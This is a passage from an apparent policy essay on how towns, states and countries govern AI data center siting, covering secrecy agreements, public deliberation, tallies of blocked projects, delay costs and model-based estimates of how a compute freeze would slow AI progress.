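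Some local governments have negotiated without nondisclosure agreements. Chaska, Minnesota, refused to sign one, and the developer continued talks and won preliminary approval. West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, secured a $10 billion data center without one and posted the land appraisals, the water and power terms and the signed deal on its website. Its president, Kenny Havard, would allow secrecy for proprietary technology but not for land sales or tax incentives. That distinction seems about right, since the reasons companies give for secrecy rarely justify hiding from residents that a project is a data center.

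Secrecy also affects the price. A developer talking to several counties knows what each has offered, but the counties cannot compare their offers. Annie Harala, who chairs the St. Louis County Board and signed an agreement over Hermantown, now thinks such agreements pit counties against one another and would probably not sign again.

Legislators have struggled to ban nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). A Minnesota bill failed in the state Senate on a 32–32 tie in 2025, and a broader one suffered a setback in the House the next spring, as Arola (2026) reported in *After setback in the House, ban on Minnesota NDAs has narrow path*. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had an easier route. In August 2026, he barred the agencies under his control from signing NDAs for data centers.

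Openness alone would satisfy only the second test. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how states govern their own AI systems, separates what a rule makes visible from what an affected person can challenge. The distinction also fits data centers well. West Feliciana's residents can read the signed contract, which is more than Hermantown's could do in 2025, but reading it does not let them change it.

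### Vetoes and bargains

A veto lets people stop a project without persuading anyone. Nearly all of the 2026 ballot measures went against data centers, and they mostly worked as vetoes. The results showed what voters wanted, but voters could make up their minds without hearing the other side.

Bargaining also differs from deliberation, because each side offers something the other wants and neither has to change its mind about what is right. In the weeks before Hermantown's final votes, Google dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks, cut the project from four buildings to three, capped their height at 33 feet instead of 50 and agreed to monitor nearby wells. It also accepted a $210 million agreement to cover decommissioning. A labor and industry advocate told the council that Google had listened, but Richard Hilton, a resident, said, "You've changed as little as possible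 to legally say that you listened."

Both could be right. Residents' complaints evidently affected the terms, and the changes benefit people who live nearby. But the concessions were about what it would take to get the project approved. The council and Google never had to explain why Hermantown should host it or what the computing was for.

The three can support one another. A developer has little reason to listen to a town that cannot refuse, so a veto may get it to negotiate. But a veto is a poor substitute for being consulted. A researcher writing for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy studied the grievances of residents in the Dutch province of North Holland and found that many were angry that nobody had asked them, rather than opposed to data centers as such. They wanted information and a chance to discuss how the sites could benefit their communities, which a yes-or-no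 vote would not have given them.

### Whether small governments can keep up

A data center company negotiates with towns regularly, but a town may negotiate such a deal only once. The company brings specialist lawyers and engineers and pays for the technical studies, while some of the town's officials may be part-time. Liu (2026), in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, concludes that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. Saline Township's settlement after it was sued is the sort of outcome we would expect if Liu is right. Peeroo and Wolf (2026), in *Responsible Data Centre Siting*, also list unequal resources and power among the reasons people in Potters Bar, north of London, opposed a data center.

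Jackson and Bernard (2026) reply in *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* that towns don't have to start from nothing, because governments, researchers and campaign groups have already published at least 17 guides. These include model zoning ordinances and advice on contracts that promise a host community jobs or money. Cuyahoga County, Ohio, tells officials how to spot an undisclosed data center project by signs such as a vague description like "technology park," an unfamiliar limited liability company, a large parcel and heavy demand for power and water. A moratorium gives officials time to use this material.

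The pauses in North Carolina show how much time local governments there think they need. Raleigh paused approvals of certain large data centers for six months in October 2026, Durham County for nine and Orange County for a year. Charlotte extended its 150-day pause to as late as October 2027.

The reply works better for writing rules than for negotiating. A council can copy a noise limit from a model ordinance in an afternoon, but to negotiate it needs a hydrologist to check the developer's water study and enough money to defend its decision on appeal, and a pause provides neither. Local officials are also unlikely to find much in a zoning guide about how to judge an AI company's plans. Oregon has tried the obvious remedy, which is to pool expertise at a higher level of government.

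### Oregon's advisory committee

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek set up a seven-member committee to recommend state policy on data centers. The state's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* page lists a county commissioner, two university teachers, an investor, the director of a business group and two co-chairs from energy policy. The committee met online seven times between February and August 2026, mostly for much of the day.

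The facilitator of Oregon's Data Center Advisory Committee asked members to come as "learners" and modeled the sessions on a "Data Center University," according to the committee's *DCAC Session 1 Facilitator Summary* (2026). The main topics were economic development, water, land use and energy. Members of the public could book one of 15 two-minute speaking slots at the end of a meeting. The committee also held more than nine hours of listening sessions and took written comments for 45 days.

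This was a serious attempt to meet the second and third tests. It did less for inclusion, because Governor Kotek chose the members and everyone else had only minutes to speak. Its effect on decisions is harder to judge. The committee's original task was a cost-benefit analysis, but Kotek changed it late in the process to a synthesis of what members had learned. The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026) describes the 20-page interim report as containing more considerations than conclusions.

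In early September, days before the committee's interim document came out, Kotek bypassed the committee on the year's biggest decision and imposed a broad pause on data centers (Webster, 2026, *Oregon governor sets broad-based pause on data centers*). The committee's co-chair had ruled out recommending a moratorium because "that was not our charge," News From The States reported.

The final report reached Kotek on December 2. It recommends halving property tax breaks for data centers, banning nondisclosure agreements, requiring clean energy and detailed water reporting, and creating a state office to oversee the industry, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). These proposals are substantial, since the tax breaks alone came to more than $450 million in 2025. Most of the proposals need action by the legislature, and none concerns what AI companies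 do with their computers.

### France's debate on Campus IA

The French case came closer to a public discussion of AI itself. Campus IA is a planned 1,400-megawatt site at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris. Its backers are the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral. They estimate it will cost €30–50 billion.

The debate was voluntary. Campus IA's *Dossier de concertation* (2025) explains that the developer and the grid company asked the CNDP to appoint neutral guarantors. The commission named Durand and Gillard and told them to make sure people could discuss whether the project was needed, as well as how to build it. Public meetings, workshops and a webinar took place over six weeks in October and November 2025. The opening meeting drew 135 people and the closing one 85.

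Participants argued about water, noise and farmland, as they would in Minnesota. They also argued about whether France should invest so much in computing, whether AI was a speculative bubble, how it would affect jobs, and how a campus with mostly foreign shareholders could make the country digitally independent. Some asked for a national moratorium on data centers and a national debate, preceded by a citizens' convention. Durand and Gillard passed that request on to the state and recommended a debate on the kind of society these technologies imply.

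So people will discuss AI at a hearing about a building if someone makes room for it, but the participants had less influence over the project itself. The backers had announced the campus at an investment summit in May 2025, months before consulting anyone. Only selected stakeholders could join the separate talks on the grid connection. In the CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026), issued in April, the guarantors acknowledged the developer's decision to go ahead and its promise to communicate better. One change to the plans had nothing to do with the debate. Surveyors found a protected bird, the corn bunting, which interrupted a zoning inquiry and altered the site's boundary.

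### South Korea's climate assembly

South Korea opened a national Climate Citizens' Assembly on May 16, 2026. It has 200 members, 20 of whom also help plan the agenda, and its recommendations are advisory. According to *AI and Data Centers* in the Climate Assembly Wiki, an unofficial archive that one of the moderators keeps, data centers are agenda item 11. The questions under that item include whether to cap data center construction around Seoul, whether to set different rules for sites that train models and sites that run them, and whether the public should have access to climate-related discoveries made with AI. An American zoning board could not consider the last two questions.

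However, the archive marks the item as "proposed." A week later, the government was still inviting the public to suggest topics before the final selection, according to *Presidential climate body opens public agenda submissions for Citizens' Climate Assembly* (Lee, 2026). AI data centers were therefore a candidate topic, and it would be premature to say that the citizens deliberated on them.

The assembly may pass the fourth test better than most. A draft decree would require government agencies to say within three months whether they will adopt the assembly's recommendations, though they could still refuse, as Lee (2026) reported in *South Korea to establish 'Climate Citizens' Assembly' under national climate body*. By contrast, the national legislature passed a special act on data centers after discussing it in only one committee, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance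 and Information Rights. (Part 1)*.

### Using AI to consult residents, or to prepare them

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and two groups of researchers have asked whether AI could do part of the job.

Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, surveyed simulated residents instead of real ones. They used census data to create 1,000 profiles with the ages, incomes, jobs and other traits found in Taylor County, Texas, home of the Abilene campus. They then had three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max) answer 13 questions about a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center as each of these people. They used GPT-5 for a second survey, of simulated residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, and the two surveys together cost $36.

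With GPT-5, 44 percent of the simulated Texans supported the project, 2 percent opposed it, and the rest were neutral. Support in Loudoun was 10 percent. Water and electricity bills were among the main worries in both places, as they are in polls of real people.

The answers depended heavily on the model. Only 20 percent of the Texans simulated by GPT-5 expected the economic effects to be positive, compared with 91 percent of those simulated by Qwen, although the profiles came from the same census data. Wu and colleagues compared their results loosely with one national poll, in which 42 percent of voters opposed a nearby data center. That poll offered no neutral option, but the simulation's 2 percent is still suspiciously low. The researchers had planned to calibrate the method against a local survey but lacked the money. They warn that synthetic opinions may not substitute for real ones.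 Even an accurate version would be a cheap early poll rather than deliberation, since the simulated residents never talk to one another and nobody is accountable to them.

Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, kept human participants and tried to prepare them better. Their system combines a map of county data with a chatbot that cites its sources and points out missing evidence. Users can also ask two characters, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, to argue over the same material. This might help because, in an earlier test with ten people, those with an ordinary chatbot tended to accept its answers and rarely opened the documents.

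In the main experiment, 15 people played residents preparing for a town hall. Each spent eight minutes with a map alone, eight with a map and a plain chatbot, and eight with the full system. As a group, they checked claims 21 times with the full system, 12 times with the plain chatbot and 5 times with the map alone. Many participants reached conditional recommendations, such as approval only if the developer disclosed its water use.

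One drawback of the full system was that references to local evidence, such as residents' testimony, numbered only 47, compared with more than 70 in each of the other conditions. In a separate technical test, the Corporate Executive made 14 of the characters' 20 unsupported claims. Some participants found the characters biased, and one called them stock figures. The document collection also leaned toward industry, as 77 of its 107 documents came from technology companies.

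With 15 participants, the counts are only suggestive. The participants worked alone, and none of them was dealing with a real data center. The system could help someone make better use of three minutes at a microphone, but Pačes-Wiles and colleagues note that it isn't connected to any actual decision.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a well-informed assembly would have to choose when to decide, and for a new technology there may be no good time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma", from the International AI Safety Report.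 Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

A data center raises the dilemma for both the building and the models. It is fairly mild for the building, because engineers can estimate noise, water and power use from existing sites, and a council can learn most of what it needs before it votes.

The first buildings at Campus IA should open in 2028 and, as at Abilene, will probably run models newer than the public debate on the project. When that debate closed in November 2025, participants were already worried that the future operators had made no firm commitments. The project named Mistral as its first customer on June 1, 2026, for up to 200 of the campus's 1,400 megawatts, according to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026).

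Once built, a model is in one way easier to change than a building, because its developer can retrain or withdraw it in days, as Anthropic's brief shutdown in June 2026 showed. But a planning board has no say at that stage. It has power over the site before anyone knows what the site will compute, and has lost most of that power by the time people know.

Collingridge's answer was to stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly. Collingridge later treated long lead times, large units and heavy capital costs as marks of an inflexible technology, and a gigawatt campus has all three. This inflexibility complicates the argument that slow infrastructure suits deliberation. A long lead time gives people longer to talk before the first commitment, but it also makes it expensive to change course afterwards, especially once a utility has built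 power plants and signed contracts to serve the campus.

### Approving a campus in stages

Staged approval applies Collingridge's advice to a data center site. A council permits the first one or two buildings, observes their effects, and votes again before the developer can add more.

Hermantown's data center campus would have suited approval in stages. In 2025 the city expected the campus to grow over about a decade, with at least 40 jobs at the first building and perhaps 100 or more eventually. After a few years of operation, residents could have checked the job count, the wells and the noise. The council instead approved an agreement for the whole project, which is now 1.7 million square feet.

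Campus IA is planned in two phases. The first consists of three buildings and a temporary 700-megawatt substation, at a cost of €8 billion. The second, starting in 2029, adds nine buildings and a permanent substation. The first phase accounts for only 16 to 27 percent of the estimated total cost, so a public body that could refuse the second would still have substantial leverage. But the developer's public timetable ends when the first phase opens and gives no date for a second decision. If the first buildings open in early 2028 and construction resumes in 2029, officials would also have at most about a year of evidence before the second phase begins.

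A second vote matters only if the first permit leaves the rest of the site undecided. Developers will resist such a permit, since lenders dislike a campus that might stop at a quarter of its planned size, and a company can choose a county that approves everything at once. After the first stage, the town has real evidence, but it may also have come to rely on the tax revenue, and refusing could feel more expensive than it did at the start.

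Staging helps less with the AI half of the dilemma, because at the second vote the council would know which models had run in the first buildings but not which would run in the next ones. In three years, however, a town can learn whether the operator kept its promises, disclosed who was renting the chips and answered questions honestly. That evidence should still be useful after the models have changed.

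## What happens when a project is refused or delayed

The third premise is that sites, power and chips limit which models companies can build and how widely people can use them. A refusal can tighten that limit only if it reduces total compute instead of moving it elsewhere.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch. It is a project of 10a Labs, which does research for AI and technology companies, and it compiles its lists with language models and human analysts, according to Exponent (2025). It sells detailed reports that warn of political risk, so it gains when that risk looks large, though its customers also have good reason to want accurate counts.

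Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts a project as blocked if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts a project as delayed if the schedule has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. When a developer revives a blocked project, it is supposed to move to the delayed list. But if the developer proposes something similar at another site nearby, that counts as a new project and the old one stays blocked, so the totals cannot show how much construction has moved to another site.

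Other trackers use different definitions. The climate news site Heatmap counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* gives the capacity of the 2025 cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a similar count by the tracker Relae. Egan, writing for Industrial Info Resources, gives that firm's count of canceled and delayed projects. The table also draws on Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026* and, for the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

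| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Blocked | 6 | $18 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Two years to March 2025 | Delayed | 10 | $46 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | Dozens | $152–156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
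| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled after local opposition | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled after local opposition | 16 | $64 billion |
| Industrial Info Resources | Construction due to start 2025–2027 | Canceled or delayed | 112 | About $58 billion |

The value of disrupted projects fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026, but the 45 projects disrupted in the second quarter still equaled more than half the number of large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and then only to 843, perhaps because every state except Hawaii already had at least one.

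Of the 16 canceled projects Relae counted, local governments formally denied seven and ruled out four more by banning data centers in their zoning codes. Developers withdrew the other five. Relae had counted seven cancellations in the same quarter a year earlier.

### Set against what companies are building

Of these totals, only Heatmap's is in gigawatts, which are a better guide to compute than dollars. Nearly 6 gigawatts of data centers opened worldwide in 2025, according to Sightline Climate figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). By Heatmap's count, opponents in the United States got almost that much capacity canceled, though the canceled projects would have opened over several later years, if at all.

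It makes more sense to compare canceled plans with other plans. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie found that the capacity of all disclosed US data center projects grew from 93 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 241 gigawatts a year later. The 4.7 gigawatts that Heatmap counted as canceled is about 2 percent of the later total. In the last three months of 2025, a slow quarter, developers announced five times as much new capacity as opponents stopped all year.

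Only a third of the 241 gigawatts was under active development. If every canceled project was as serious as the projects in that third, opponents removed the equivalent of about 6 percent of that capacity. The true share is probably between the two figures. It may have risen in 2026 because cancellations have increased, but the pipeline may have grown too.

Dollar totals are harder to interpret because an announced investment is what a developer says it will spend if it builds everything it has planned, often over many years. In North Carolina, Energy Storage Solutions proposed a $19.2 billion AI campus in Edgecombe County, then dropped it in the summer of 2026. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) lists delays, local resistance and investors' concerns among the reasons. The county commissioners voted to return the company's deposit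 on the land. Nobody can say how much of the $19.2 billion the company would have spent, and its investors might have ended the project even without local resistance. Data Center Watch warns against attributing such outcomes to opposition alone.

Announced prices also differ in what they include. Two projects in the first Data Center Watch report, one of 50 megawatts for $500 million and one of 300 megawatts for $3 billion, both cost $10 million per megawatt. That is a third of Epoch AI's estimate for a fully equipped AI data center, so the developers probably left out the chips. The $68 billion of projects disrupted in the second quarter of 2026 would represent nearly 7 gigawatts if they were all priced that way, but only a little over 2 if the prices included chips. In the latter case, most of the "lost" investment would be for computers that the companies could install elsewhere.

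Other errors make the figures too low. The first report gives no value for three of its 16 projects, two of them Amazon's, so the $64 billion total excludes them. Trackers also cannot count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

### Projects that moved, shrank or died

In May 2024 the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan west of Phoenix after residents fought the rezoning. Three months later, with the mayor's support already secured, it announced a similar project nearby, close to Buckeye's airport. Data Center Watch lists $18 billion of projects as blocked over two years, a total that would be about $4 billion without Tract's original plan.

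Provident Realty Advisors gave up a $1.3 billion project in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024. Its proposal for neighboring Burns Harbor met the same resistance that summer. The company withdrew the Burns Harbor proposal in October to rework it and had not submitted a new version by the following March.

DC Blox first proposed a building of up to 195,000 square feet in Henrico County, Virginia, then came back with a plan for 65,000 square feet on the same land. Opponents got a smaller building farther from their homes, but they lost most of their say over it because the new site needed no rezoning and the county had only a site plan to review.

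Other developers wait, or build what they already have permission for. The planning commission in Santa Clara, California, refused GI Partners a permit in March 2024, but the city council granted it in August. In July 2026, commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, refused to let a project called Tango expand into a large AI data center, but construction continued under approvals from 2016 (Lopez, 2026, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*).

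Some projects are abandoned. The largest is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, which would have put 22 million square feet of data centers beside a Civil War battlefield. After the state's court of appeals held that its rezonings were void, the developer QTS ended the project in July 2026 and dropped a further appeal, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). The 2025 Data Center Watch report had listed the project as delayed, and its $24.7 billion made up more than half of the delayed total. Also in July 2026, the county board voted down a plan amendment for another very large data center (Williams, *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*, 2026). Near Atlanta, the owner of a proposed data center site in Clayton County decided to pursue housing there instead, WSB-TV's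 *Developer abandons data center plan in metro Atlanta city* (2026) reported.

Even a canceled project may not reduce total computing capacity. QTS and its partner, Compass, build data centers for other companies to rent. Their would-be tenants may have rented elsewhere, and none of the trackers records where tenants go. The cases show that refusals can change where and how a developer builds, but there is very little evidence on whether any AI company ended up with less compute.

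### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019, Singapore's government stopped releasing land for new data centers and largely stopped approving them on other land. The country is small, imports nearly all its fuel, and used about 7 percent of its electricity on data centers in 2020. The pause lasted until January 2022.

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, had cheaper land and more power, and was close enough to serve customers there with almost no lag. It had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021. By 2024 it had several hundred megawatts running, and well over a gigawatt counting sites planned or under construction.

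Much of the growth that Singapore turned away evidently went to Johor. But the AI boom, which began in late 2022 after the pause had ended, would have brought data centers to Johor in any case. Hardly any had opened there two years into the pause, which suggests that relocation can be slow, so a region can lose some capacity for a few years before a neighbor replaces it.

Singapore resumed approving data centers through competitive bidding. In 2022 it invited bids for a small amount of capacity and published the criteria, which included energy efficiency, plans to cut carbon emissions, and the project's contribution to Singapore's economy and international connections. It received more than 20 proposals. In July 2023 it picked four, totaling about 80 megawatts, from Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. In a 2024 plan it promised at least 300 megawatts more,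 and in December 2025 it opened a second round of bidding.

An American county usually judges one application at a time and knows little about what else the developer might build. Singapore could compare more than 20 applications and choose the ones that offered it most. It could do this because the companies particularly wanted to be near its undersea cables and banks, and because no other local government in Singapore could give them a permit. Officials made the choice without a public vote.

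Johor has since become more selective about data centers. A state committee set up in 2024 to vet them had reportedly rejected nearly 30 percent of applications by November of that year, partly to protect water and power supplies. Elsewhere in Asia, developers have built upward because land is scarce. Fortune (2026) reported in September that data centers in crowded cities already reach 10 or 11 stories and stand close to homes.

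### What a year's delay costs

A developer that is refused and builds elsewhere still loses time, which may be the most valuable thing a host can take from it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years. They then changed one assumption at a time to see how much value a US site would lose:

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
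| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| The state withdraws its usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | About $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Such a site takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the owner still receives the money, only later. But during the delay, the money already spent earns nothing and interest builds up on the owner's loans. If the owner also develops AI models, they may fall behind its rivals' models and attract fewer customers.

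The same arithmetic gives a loss of about $5.5 billion a year, or $15 million a day, for a gigawatt campus, which is ten times the size. This assumes that costs and revenues grow in proportion to size, that computing keeps its 2026 price, and that the delay holds up the whole campus. Most large campuses open in stages, and if only the first quarter were a year late, the loss would be closer to $1.4 billion. It would be smaller still if the company could use the waiting chips at another site.

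Even the lower figure is more than the roughly $1 billion that a gigawatt campus would pay its host community at the rate New York suggests. Scaled up in the same way, a three-month delay would cost the developer about $1.8 billion. A developer should therefore agree to pay New York's rate if doing so would let it open three months sooner. A town board that controls how quickly a project is approved is in a strong position to ask for money, quieter cooling fans or a smaller building.

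A developer will not pay more than it would cost to go elsewhere. If the town's site could open three months before the developer's next best choice, the town could hold out for terms worth up to $1.8 billion more than the other location is asking. If a second county can offer the same opening date, the town loses that advantage, and the two have reason to underbid each other, especially when secrecy agreements keep them from comparing offers.

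States competing for data centers offer tax incentives that are worth, by the model's estimate, about 60 percent as much to a developer as avoiding a year's delay. Many states are therefore paying companies to come when they could be charging them for faster development. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. A town keeps more of its bargaining power if its site has something rare, above all a large supply of electricity that is ready to use.

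### Whether many refusals add up

The news site Vox has objected that canceling data centers town by town is a blunt way to influence AI and will not meaningfully slow it. The figures so far support the second claim. Opponents canceled between 2 and 6 percent of planned US capacity in 2025, and some of that has probably moved elsewhere. The method is also blunt, because a zoning vote stops a data center regardless of whether its computers would be used for medical research or for generating fake videos.

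Campaigners reply that the refusals are starting to have a combined effect. Adam McKay, who directed *Don't Look Up*, and Philip Eubanks, head of the Climate Emergency Fund, argue that communities are winning and that donors should back local groups. The fund has given half its money to such groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*.

There is a reasonable argument for their optimism. A developer can move a project only if another place will accept it, and refusals now spread from one place to the next. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2026 after Google proposed its campus in neighboring Hermantown. Data Center Watch reported in September that Harpersville, Alabama, had passed a six-month moratorium because developers had approached the towns around it. Independence County, Arkansas, has barred data centers through 2031.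 Developers also cannot count on support in conservative areas. In districts with large proposals, 55 percent of the politicians who had publicly opposed the projects by early 2025 were Republicans.

Delays could also matter even if no project is cancelled. If opponents delayed half of all new capacity by six months, new capacity would arrive three months late on average. At the rate the largest sites have been growing, three months of growth is a noticeable amount of compute.

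Local opposition delays a project's opening only if the project is waiting for local approval. Developers planned to open 140 data centers in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. The causes included power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition (Hiar (2026), *Data center construction delays grow*). If a campus faces a four-year wait for a grid connection, a six-month zoning dispute need not delay its opening, provided the utility keeps working on the connection. Much of the delay that opponents cause may therefore overlap with delays that would have happened anyway.

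Any large effect would also take time to appear. Most projects due in 2027 are already under way, and those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027*. The article gives no source for its figures, but the pattern fits the lead times. Vox's objection looks right for the data centers opening now, but it could prove wrong for those opening at the end of the decade if refusals keep increasing and power becomes easier to get.

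Widespread refusals or delays in the United States would send some compute abroad, as Singapore's went to Johor. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of ten countries for a data center, but an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The same model gives a reason to doubt that all of the refused compute would go abroad, because most of the other countries are already slower than the United States, and a rush of new projects would lengthen their queues for power.

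### Who ends up with the projects

If rich towns refuse data centers and poor ones cannot, local vetoes move the noise and pollution to the people least able to object. In *Dumping in Dixie* (1990), the sociologist Robert Bullard described this happening with landfills and other hazardous sites. As middle-class white neighborhoods learned to fight such projects, companies and officials put the sites near Black communities, which had less money and political influence.

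The same may be happening with data centers. Fighting one takes lawyers, free evenings and a government with the power to refuse it, and counties in Texas and West Virginia largely lack that power. Bans are concentrated in metropolitan areas, which may also be pushing construction into rural ones. But rural land is cheaper and easier to assemble into a large site, so developers might have gone there anyway.

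The first Colossus data center is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood in Memphis that already had heavy industry nearby. The burden is clearly unequal, but the case is weaker evidence that refusals by richer towns push data centers into poorer places, because xAI wanted an empty factory it could fill quickly and had not been turned away by a richer town.

Poorer places do not always lose, either. Edgecombe County, where the $19.2 billion plan collapsed, is majority Black and among the poorest counties in North Carolina. Some places with few jobs, such as Jay, Maine, want a data center. A town that accepts one after weighing the noise against the tax revenue is in a different position from a town that had no power to refuse.

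Refusals elsewhere should improve the terms for willing towns, because the developer has fewer alternatives. A poor county will get better terms only if it knows what its approval is worth and can afford to wait. A state could help by setting a minimum payment that no county may undercut.

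## How far limiting new compute limits AI models

Opponents have so far stopped only a few percent of planned US data center capacity, and some of that has probably moved elsewhere. Even if the supply of AI compute stopped growing altogether, models would still improve, because companies would keep their chips, staff and ideas. It is harder to say how much the improvement would slow.

### What keeps running during a freeze

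A construction freeze reduces the computing capacity that companies add each year, but it does not shut down the chips already running.

The effect of freezing a company's compute increases over time and depends on how fast that compute would otherwise have grown. OpenAI's was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year in 2025. A company that starts with 100 units of compute and grows at that rate has 220 after one year, 484 after two and 1,065 after three. If its compute stays at 100, it has 45 percent of what it would have had after one year, 21 percent after two and 9 percent after three.

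Unless a freeze on data center approvals also halted sites already under construction, compute would keep growing for perhaps two years after the last approval. Owners could also keep putting more efficient chips into existing buildings. Published estimates of a "compute freeze" therefore assume something stricter than a ban on new data centers.

### Moving compute from customers to research

Companies could also move chips they already have from serving customers to training the next model.

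A company has limited room to increase its research compute by moving chips away from customers. In 2025, about 60 percent of Anthropic's estimated compute spending already went to training and experiments, so moving every chip from customers to research would have raised its research compute by about two-thirds. Ordinary growth of 2.2 times a year would have brought the same increase in eight months, and Anthropic would have kept its customers.

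The final training run of a new model has more room to grow, because it uses only a minority of research compute. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly. If the total grows 2.2 times a year, the share must more than double annually to sustain that pace, so the estimate implies that the share could grow two- to fivefold. If the total did not grow at all, the same increase in share would sustain that pace for only six months to a year, and developers may have already used some of it.

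If compute became scarce, customers would pay more for it, and a company that needed money might instead sell more inference and do less research. The company would therefore choose whether the freeze affected users or future models.

### An estimate from the AI Futures Model

The most detailed estimate of a freeze's effect comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", which a company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

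In early 2026 one of the model's developers ran it with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, and held compute for training and experiments constant from a chosen date. The last column of the table gives the further time until superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at practically every mental task.

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Wait after that date | From automated coder to superintelligence |
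|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | – | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | About 4 years |

The developer also worked out roughly why the model gives such a large effect for 2027. The calculation concerns "research effort", which is how fast a company can find better algorithms:

1. Ten times more compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year, and the model expects that to slow to twofold by 2030. Growth of that size raises research effort by a factor of 1.3 to 1.55 a year.
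2. A hundred times more coding labor gives about twice the effort, which the developer raised to three times to allow for other research staff. Human labor was growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5. That raises effort by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2 a year.
3. The middle values are about 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labor. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms give each one's share: 0.34 for compute and 0.14 for labor. Compute therefore supplies about 70 percent of the growth in research effort.

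If compute stops growing, research effort grows at only 30 percent of its old rate. Algorithmic progress slows less than that at first, because the company keeps the compute it already has and loses only the extra compute it would have gained later. The developer judged that algorithms would improve at half their normal speed on average over about 12 years. The company also loses the growth in training compute, which by this estimate accounts for about half of all progress. Overall progress therefore falls to about a quarter of its normal speed, so progress that would have taken three years takes twelve.

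The same reasoning explains why a freeze in 2029 has a much smaller effect. The milestone is then only 1.2 years away, so algorithms keep improving at close to full speed until the company reaches it. The company loses little besides the growth in training compute, and the wait slightly less than doubles.

### How firm the estimate is

Several of the inputs are guesses. The 2.5 figure comes from interviews and surveys of AI researchers, not from an experiment that took compute away. Compute would supply just over half of the growth in effort if the true figure were 1.5, and nearly four-fifths if it were 4. The developer had Claude draw the curve for the gradual slowdown in algorithmic progress and marked it as possibly wrong. The rough calculation agrees with the full model, but both use the same inputs, so their agreement isn't evidence that the inputs are right.

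The calculation also leaves out automation. As AI takes over more coding, a company's labor supply can grow without hiring, which would weaken the effect of a freeze. But extra coders are of little use without chips to test their ideas on, and in the model, coding labor alone can raise research effort by at most a factor of 15. The developer thought these effects might roughly cancel out.

The dates are less reliable than the ratios. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing only the one that sets whether growth in time horizons speeds up could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

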